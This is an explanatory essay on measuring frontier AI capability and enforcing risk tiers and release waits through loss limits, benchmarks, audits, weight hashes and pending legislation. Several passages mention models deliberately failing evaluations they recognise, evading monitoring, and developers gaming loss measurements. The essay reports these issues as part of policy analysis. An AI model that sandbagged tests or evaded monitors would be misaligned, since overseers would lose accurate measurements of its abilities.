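In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. To measure its loss, the developer gives it text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. A lower loss L means better predictions. Raising e to the power L gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The loss is therefore also called log-perplexity.

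In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's model losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. The last two columns of the table below convert them, assuming natural logarithms.

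| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki doesn't know what those further abilities will be and says that developers may not be testing for them yet. This is the best argument for using loss. A test for bioweapons knowledge can't detect an ability its designers never thought of, but a fall in loss at least indicates that something new may be coming.

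Under the proposal, developers would adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and agree not to pass a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One milestone would be finding a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning to see what it is planning.

A limit of this kind would respond to faster progress, unlike a fixed wait. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

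That acceleration could be partly an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI used a small set of code from its own codebase, and Toby Ord suspects that this shaped the curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports his view but expresses doubt about it. The post also raises the possibility that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how it divides text into tokens.

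### Why a limit on loss would leak

Kaplan made three objections to a limit on loss, summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A developer can change the loss by altering how it trains the model or formats the test. Such a limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model capable.

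The evidence for the first of these is strong. oaoage reproduces figures that compare loss with Anthropic's index of overall capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable model of the four. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

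Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how fast capability would keep rising under a limit on pretraining loss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, a year of progress would take about two years under such a limit. Ivanov is unsure whether it would be, and treats this halving as the most a limit could achieve, because companies would put more effort into the kinds of training it still allowed.

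Comparing companies is a smaller problem than it first appears. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's view that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves are comparable, because each company used its own data and units. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) adds that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token.

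If the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 91, a company that splits the passage into 100 tokens reports a loss of 0.91, the same as GPT-4's, while a company that splits it into 130 tokens reports 0.70 for equally good predictions. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. An independent body could test every company's models on the same text.

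Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gave Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing that letter would be infinite. An auditor would spot this immediately, but a subtler version could work. If a developer made its model give one token in every 200 a probability of one in a million, each of those tokens would add about 13.8 to the total loss. The average loss would rise by roughly 0.07, enough to make a loss of 0.69 look like 0.76.

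Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to see whether hidden abilities came back. They admit that some cases would be unclear. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could also change its loss.

Larsen and colleagues share Wang's worry that better training methods would accumulate while a limit was in force, and add that thieves could steal the methods not yet used. They still favour a limit, because even a temporary one slows progress now and gives companies a standard to amend. Their argument seems reasonable for a voluntary agreement that companies revise every few months. But a statutory tier based only on loss would leave out too much of what makes a model capable.

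### One score from many benchmarks

An index of benchmark scores includes the gains from reinforcement learning because it measures the finished model. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

This lets the index outlast any single benchmark, because it can drop a test once scores level off and add a harder one. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and a legal threshold of 95% would never have applied to anyone.

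The choice of tests still affects the result. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. A law that set a tier at 150 would have to specify which version to use. A company that could choose the benchmarks could leave out those on which its model did best.

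A general score is also a weak guide to particular dangers. A model that is excellent at law and poor at virology could have the same score as one with the opposite strengths. The index works better for a rule like Amodei's, which applies to any model significantly more capable than earlier ones, than for deciding which models need protection against bioweapons misuse.

Kaplan would use several measures together. oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last may be the hardest to measure, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

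### Tests for dangerous abilities

The leading companies base their own tiers on specific dangers. Their safety frameworks list abilities that would be intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and assessors measure how much the model raises their success rate.

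The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI still used these levels when it classified Astra in September 2026.

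Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, several depend on whether a model's help would add to expected harm at a severe scale, so they mix capability with risk. When a model reaches a level, the company prepares a case that its safeguards are adequate and reviews that case before general release. For the levels about AI research, large-scale internal use also requires a review.

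Anthropic used to tie its thresholds to numbered AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. It now also publishes risk reports, in which it argues from a model's abilities and safeguards together. One of its current thresholds is the "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Even outside assessors with unusual access found this hard to judge. METR says much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

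None of these tiers limits how quickly a company can update its models. They require safeguards, and a release waits only if the safeguards aren't ready. A company that already has good classifiers could put a model in a higher tier and release it the same week. This makes the tiers easier for companies to accept, but a legislature that wanted to use them to limit the speed of updates would have to add that limit.

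A company that updates its model often must also decide when to repeat the tests. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, but a company may not know about the gain until it has run the tests. It could run quick automated tests on every version and repeat the slow human trials when the automated scores differ enough from those of the last fully tested version.

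### When a test can't rule a level out

Suppose 4 of 40 novices complete the simulation without a model, and 8 of another 40 complete it with a model's help. The success rate is 10 percentage points higher with the model, but with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 25. The result could come from a model that is useless to novices or from one that is very dangerous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 20%, the developer would need about 200 people in each group.

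Companies have usually handled such doubts by applying the stricter safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level because it could no longer rule out that the model needed those safeguards, though it hadn't established that the model did. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its main levels so that staff can prepare before a model reaches a main level.

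Caution cost companies fairly little in these cases, since most customers never ask about pathogens and hardly notice a classifier that blocks such requests. If reaching a level also meant keeping the model from customers for 60 days, the same uncertain result could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies would then have a much stronger reason to conclude that their tests had ruled the danger out. Their past caution is therefore only weak evidence of how they would behave under a speed limit.

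A company that wanted a low score could get one without falsifying anything, because scores depend on the tools, prompts and surrounding software that testers give the model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for agents with and without this kind of optimisation, because the difference can be large. The company could give its testers a week and basic tools, while an attacker might have months and much better tools.

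A model could also distort the results by deliberately failing a test it recognised. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated. A good score is therefore fairly reliable evidence that a model has an ability, but a model may score poorly only because the testers failed to bring the ability out.

### What the Oxford convening recommended

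In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss what good risk tiers would need. The resulting memo by Caputo and colleagues recommends basing tiers on estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm where the numbers are reliable enough, as in nuclear safety and aviation. Where they aren't, it recommends that risk managers write out a set of harmful scenarios and assign tiers by how much of a scenario has come true. It recommends using capability alone only when neither method works.

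Defining tiers by harm gives developers credit for safeguards. Suppose the top tier begins at a 1% yearly chance of an attack costing $1 billion. A developer could leave that tier by showing that a new classifier had cut the chance to 0.5%. If tiers were based purely on capability, the classifier would not change the developer's tier. But the estimate of that chance might easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the developer would produce most of it.

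Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a good place to start because attacks already leave records. They also expected AI to cause small harms in weakly defended systems before large harms in well-defended ones, which would give forecasters data. The Hugging Face incident fits that expectation. But if models now improve much faster than they did in 2025, there may be little time between a minor incident and a serious one.

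The most practical recommendation is a safety buffer that allows for measurement error. The trial with 40 novices in each group has an error of about 15 points. If the higher tier begins at a true gain of 20 points, any model with a measured gain above 5 should go in that tier, including this one, which measured 10. With 200 people in each group, the error falls to about 7 points and the cutoff rises to 13, so a model that still measured 10 would stay in the lower tier. This gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test. The memo recommends larger buffers in higher tiers, where a mistake does more damage.

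The memo also recommends that developers assign tiers repeatedly. They would begin with a forecast based on planned compute and data, then check the model during pretraining and again after each later stage. After release, a new tool or technique might strengthen hundreds of old models at once. The memo suggests grouping similar models and testing one from each group, if similar models turn out to improve by similar amounts.

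Companies now mostly decide how much risk is acceptable. The memo argues that governments should decide this after public debate, but it doesn't settle how that process should work. Even if better measurement shows that a release carries a 1% chance of disaster, someone still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

### From a model's tier to the risk of one deployment

A capability tier describes a model, while people are harmed by particular deployments of it. Suppose 200 people a year would try to use a certain model to make a weapon, and each would have a 1% chance of success with its full help. The expected number of successes depends on how the developer offers the model:

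| Deployment | People who get the model's full help | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted laboratories only | 2 | 0.02 |
| Public chatbot whose classifiers stop 95% of attempts | 10 | 0.1 |
| Published weights, with the safeguards removed | 200 | 2 |

The weights are the same in all three rows, but the risk varies a hundredfold. Tools can also change the risk without changing the weights, and an employee can connect a model to a bank's network in minutes. Caputo and colleagues therefore want assessors to consider who the users are, what attackers could do with the model, and how likely attackers are to get past its defences. Governments would have to supply some of this information, since an AI company can't easily gather information on terrorist groups.

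A speed limit on public updates should therefore depend on the deployment, so that a developer can repair the laboratory version quickly but wait before giving the public version a new tool. How well a company guards its weights should instead depend on what the model could do without safeguards, even if it has only a handful of approved users. Anyone who steals the weights from the laboratory deployment can remove the safeguards, which moves the model from the first row of the table to something close to the last.

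## Can tiers and waiting periods be enforced?

A risk tier has little effect if companies decide for themselves whether they belong in it and nobody checks. New York City has regulated hiring software in roughly this way since July 2023, with poor results. Frontier developers should be easier to police because there are only a handful of them, but few governments have clear legal power to impose a waiting period on them.

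### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, though applicants could still sue under discrimination law.

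For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law. New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule the other factors. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and they don't have to publish the decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has an exempt one, or is ignoring the law.

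Nearly all the posted audits showed ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. Most hiring tools may meet that threshold, but an employer whose tool scores 0.6 has a reason to decide that the tool is exempt, so the published audits may well make hiring software look fairer than it is.

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors criticised the city's handling of complaints and found mistakes in its compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that they found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, where the city had found one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises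 Improvements* that the city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The fines don't make up for such weak detection. An employer pays up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost about $547,000. If inspectors catch one breach in 17, even an employer that the city inspects faces an expected fine of about $32,000.

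The EU's exemption for minor tasks also relies on companies to classify themselves, but it requires them to record their reasons and register the system. New York could similarly require every large employer to list its hiring tools and explain why each one is covered or exempt. If one statement in ten were wrong, an inspector who checked 30 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. This works only if the inspector can recognise a wrong statement, and the city's record so far suggests it would need better-trained staff to do so.

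### Who can make a frontier developer wait?

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The review is voluntary, as is an accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the White House in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company has agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could comply and still release several models before its first audit is done.

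The administration has had more influence in practice than these documents suggest, since it has already delayed releases by pressuring companies. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that the administration improvised with powers whose legal basis is questionable. A company that sued might win, so this kind of control depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the White House.

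Three states have their own frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The laws require developers to publish safety information, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. These laws can expose a careless developer, but they mostly let developers choose their own release dates.

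The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't require approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale, so the AI Office will usually deal with a model that people already use.

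Fines would have to be very large to enforce a long delay. If a developer loses $200 million a week in sales, as assumed earlier, holding back a model for 60 days costs it $1.7 billion. A $3 million state penalty is trivial by comparison, and the European maximum of $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover is slightly less than the cost of waiting. Amodei's wait would be cheaper to obey because the developer could still sell the model, but a company that expected a big research advantage might still prefer to pay the fine. A regulator therefore needs the power to order a company to stop, with serious consequences for executives who ignore the order.

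### The three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What it could delay or block | Direct power over the pace of development |
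|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Models the government finds dangerous | None |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Any advanced model, until the regulator approves its release | None |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models that miss government standards or seem unacceptably dangerous | Limits on how fast capabilities, or the inputs to development, may grow |

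The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts differ most in what happens if the regulator is slow. Under MONITOR, a developer can't release an advanced model until it has approval, so an overworked agency would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, and the government has to act to stop a model, so some dangerous models would get through if the agency were overworked.

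The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's proposal. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would also test models before companies used them internally. The bill's one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

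Its main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. A company that released models ten weeks apart, the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could release seven more in that time.

A new law could also leave the government with less power than it has now. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Clear legal conditions for blocking a model protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but if the conditions are too narrow, the government could lose its informal influence and gain little in return.

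Any of these laws would also need enough staff to carry it out. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this point about a similar proposal, which would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors would.

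The workload looks manageable for a reviewing agency if the law covers only major models. Suppose five companies each release one every ten weeks, and each review takes six people 20 working days. That is 26 reviews a year, or about 14 full-time staff. If each company instead had to submit an update every week, the agency would need about 140. It couldn't review every version from a company on Cursor's five-hour cycle, which produces about 1,750 a year.

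### Fingerprints and computing records

A regulator with enough power and staff still has to find out whether a company waited. In Anna Wang's scheme, the developer starts the wait by filing a hash of the model's weights. A standard hashing method such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a code of 256 binary digits, and the chance that two different models would share a code is negligible. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, so the developer can file it without revealing them.

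The filing proves that the checkpoint existed by a certain date, but it doesn't show which model the company's researchers are using. To check that, the auditor has to choose some of the company's servers at random and recalculate the hash of the weights loaded on them. If 2% of the servers were running a model that hadn't finished its waiting period, checking 150 servers would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The company must not be able to choose the servers or learn about the check in time to swap the model.

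Harmless changes also alter the hash. Companies often round a model's weights so that it runs more cheaply, which barely affects its abilities but completely changes its hash. The auditor's software could repeat the rounding in the company's data centre and confirm that the result matches. It is harder to confirm that further training is harmless, because an auditor can't tell from a hash whether the training changed the model's behaviour slightly or a great deal.

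A dishonest company might never file its best model. Computing records could help reveal this. An auditor would work out how many operations the company's chips could have done, then subtract the training, experiments and customer use that the company can document. A large remainder would suggest a hidden project. The cap on research computing that Lifland and Dean propose would need similar accounting.

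Small percentage errors matter in these accounts because the totals are so large. A company with a million chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 60 days. A 5% error in the auditor's estimate would be about 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a model at California's threshold for a frontier model. The auditor could reduce the error by checking electricity use and inspecting the largest jobs individually. The auditor would still have to decide what each job was for, and an experiment that improves a customer product may also improve the next model.

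### Incident reports and embedded evaluators

Regulators can use incident reports to decide when to look more closely or lengthen a wait. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and created a register of developers, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill sorted developers into tiers, with each tier adding to the duties of the one below. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

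But companies can report only what they notice, and they have reasons to play down what they find. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups said in a September letter to the Senate that AI companies hadn't been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. A regulator shouldn't treat a lack of reports as good news. If four companies each report ten incidents in a year and a fifth reports none, the regulator should probably inspect the fifth first.

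An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. They could attend meetings, read internal messages and ask an engineer which model wrote yesterday's code. This would help with questions that hashes and computing records can't settle, such as whether a piece of work counts as AI research. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies and for a law requiring every company to have them.

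Evaluators who spend years in one company's office may start to adopt the company's views or hope for a job there. Nuclear regulators have the same problem with inspectors who work full-time at power plants, and limit it by moving inspectors to other sites after several years. AI evaluators would also need a legal right to see evidence and report what they find. If the company could end their access at any time, they would have a strong reason to avoid upsetting it.

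### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has already tested how much a careful outside reviewer can establish. It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, and published the assessment on 20 October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. This reassurance won't last, because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. A regulator couldn't use the July finding to approve a much stronger model, even if the company trained and monitored it in the same way.

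METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. That limits how much weight its agreement deserves. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If reviewers would report a low risk 95% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is high, their report of a low risk only reduces that chance to 14%. If they would wrongly report a low risk only 10% of the time when it is high, the chance would fall below 3%. Better methods would therefore help far more than a second review with the same weaknesses.

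Access also made a difference, because examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence for giving evaluators a right to see unpublished material, but the public then has to trust METR's account of that material.

The review's outcome didn't determine what Anthropic was allowed to do. A waiting period for reviewing a model would have little effect if the company could go ahead whatever the reviewers found. The law would need to specify what happens when reviewers can't rule out a serious danger, which will probably be common. It could extend the wait, or allow only limited uses until there is better evidence.

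### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment may have no release date to trigger a rule, and some laws apply only once a company puts a model on the market.

The law can cover internal use directly, as the SAFE AI Act would, and a company would struggle to keep a widespread breach secret. If 500 employees know that researchers are using a model too early, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will. Whistleblower protections could raise each employee's chance of reporting.

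This safeguard weakens as AI does more of the research. If only 20 people supervise thousands of AI agents, the same 1% chance per person gives an 18% chance of at least one report. Random checks of the servers don't depend on how many people know, so they become more important as companies automate their research.

### Published weights and companies outside the rule

Regulators cannot recall published weights. They can order large hosting companies to stop offering the model, but this would inconvenience ordinary users without stopping a determined criminal. It would be better to require the waiting period before publication. This is one of the easiest waiting periods to enforce, because everyone can see when a company publishes weights. In the meantime, the developer could offer the model through its own service and could still withdraw it there. None of this would stop a foreign developer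 from publishing a dangerous model, so governments would still need the outside defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Companies outside a rule may also gain from it. Amodei's waiting period would let a developer sell its new model before using it for its own frontier research. A rival that the law didn't cover could buy access on the first day and use the model to catch up. The law could prevent much of this by forbidding every frontier developer, not just the one that made the model, to use it for frontier research until the wait ends. The seller could help by checking its customer records for such use, and would have good reason to.

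A foreign rival could hide behind another customer's account, and American law couldn't easily punish the rival. But it would still have to pay the seller for access, and it wouldn't get the weights or the training methods. If the waits stay at a few months, this access would probably reduce an American lead rather than end it. The case for going ahead with national rules weakens as the waits get longer or foreign rivals get closer.

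### Antitrust claims

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and a promise by several companies to delay better products could look like one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development.

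Public support for the same policy is weak evidence of an agreement, since each leader could have reached that view separately. American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The companies would have a weaker legal defense if they privately agreed on release dates or limits on their models' capabilities. OpenAI's proposal for common limits on pretraining loss could raise this problem if the companies adopted it on their own.

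Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies share test results and reports of dangerous behaviour without discussing prices or launch plans.

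A law that made every frontier developer wait would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government and wouldn't need a promise from its rivals. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Until Congress passes such a law, a company can safely announce its own wait, as Anthropic did with its 14-day trial, as long as the wait isn't part of a deal with competitors.
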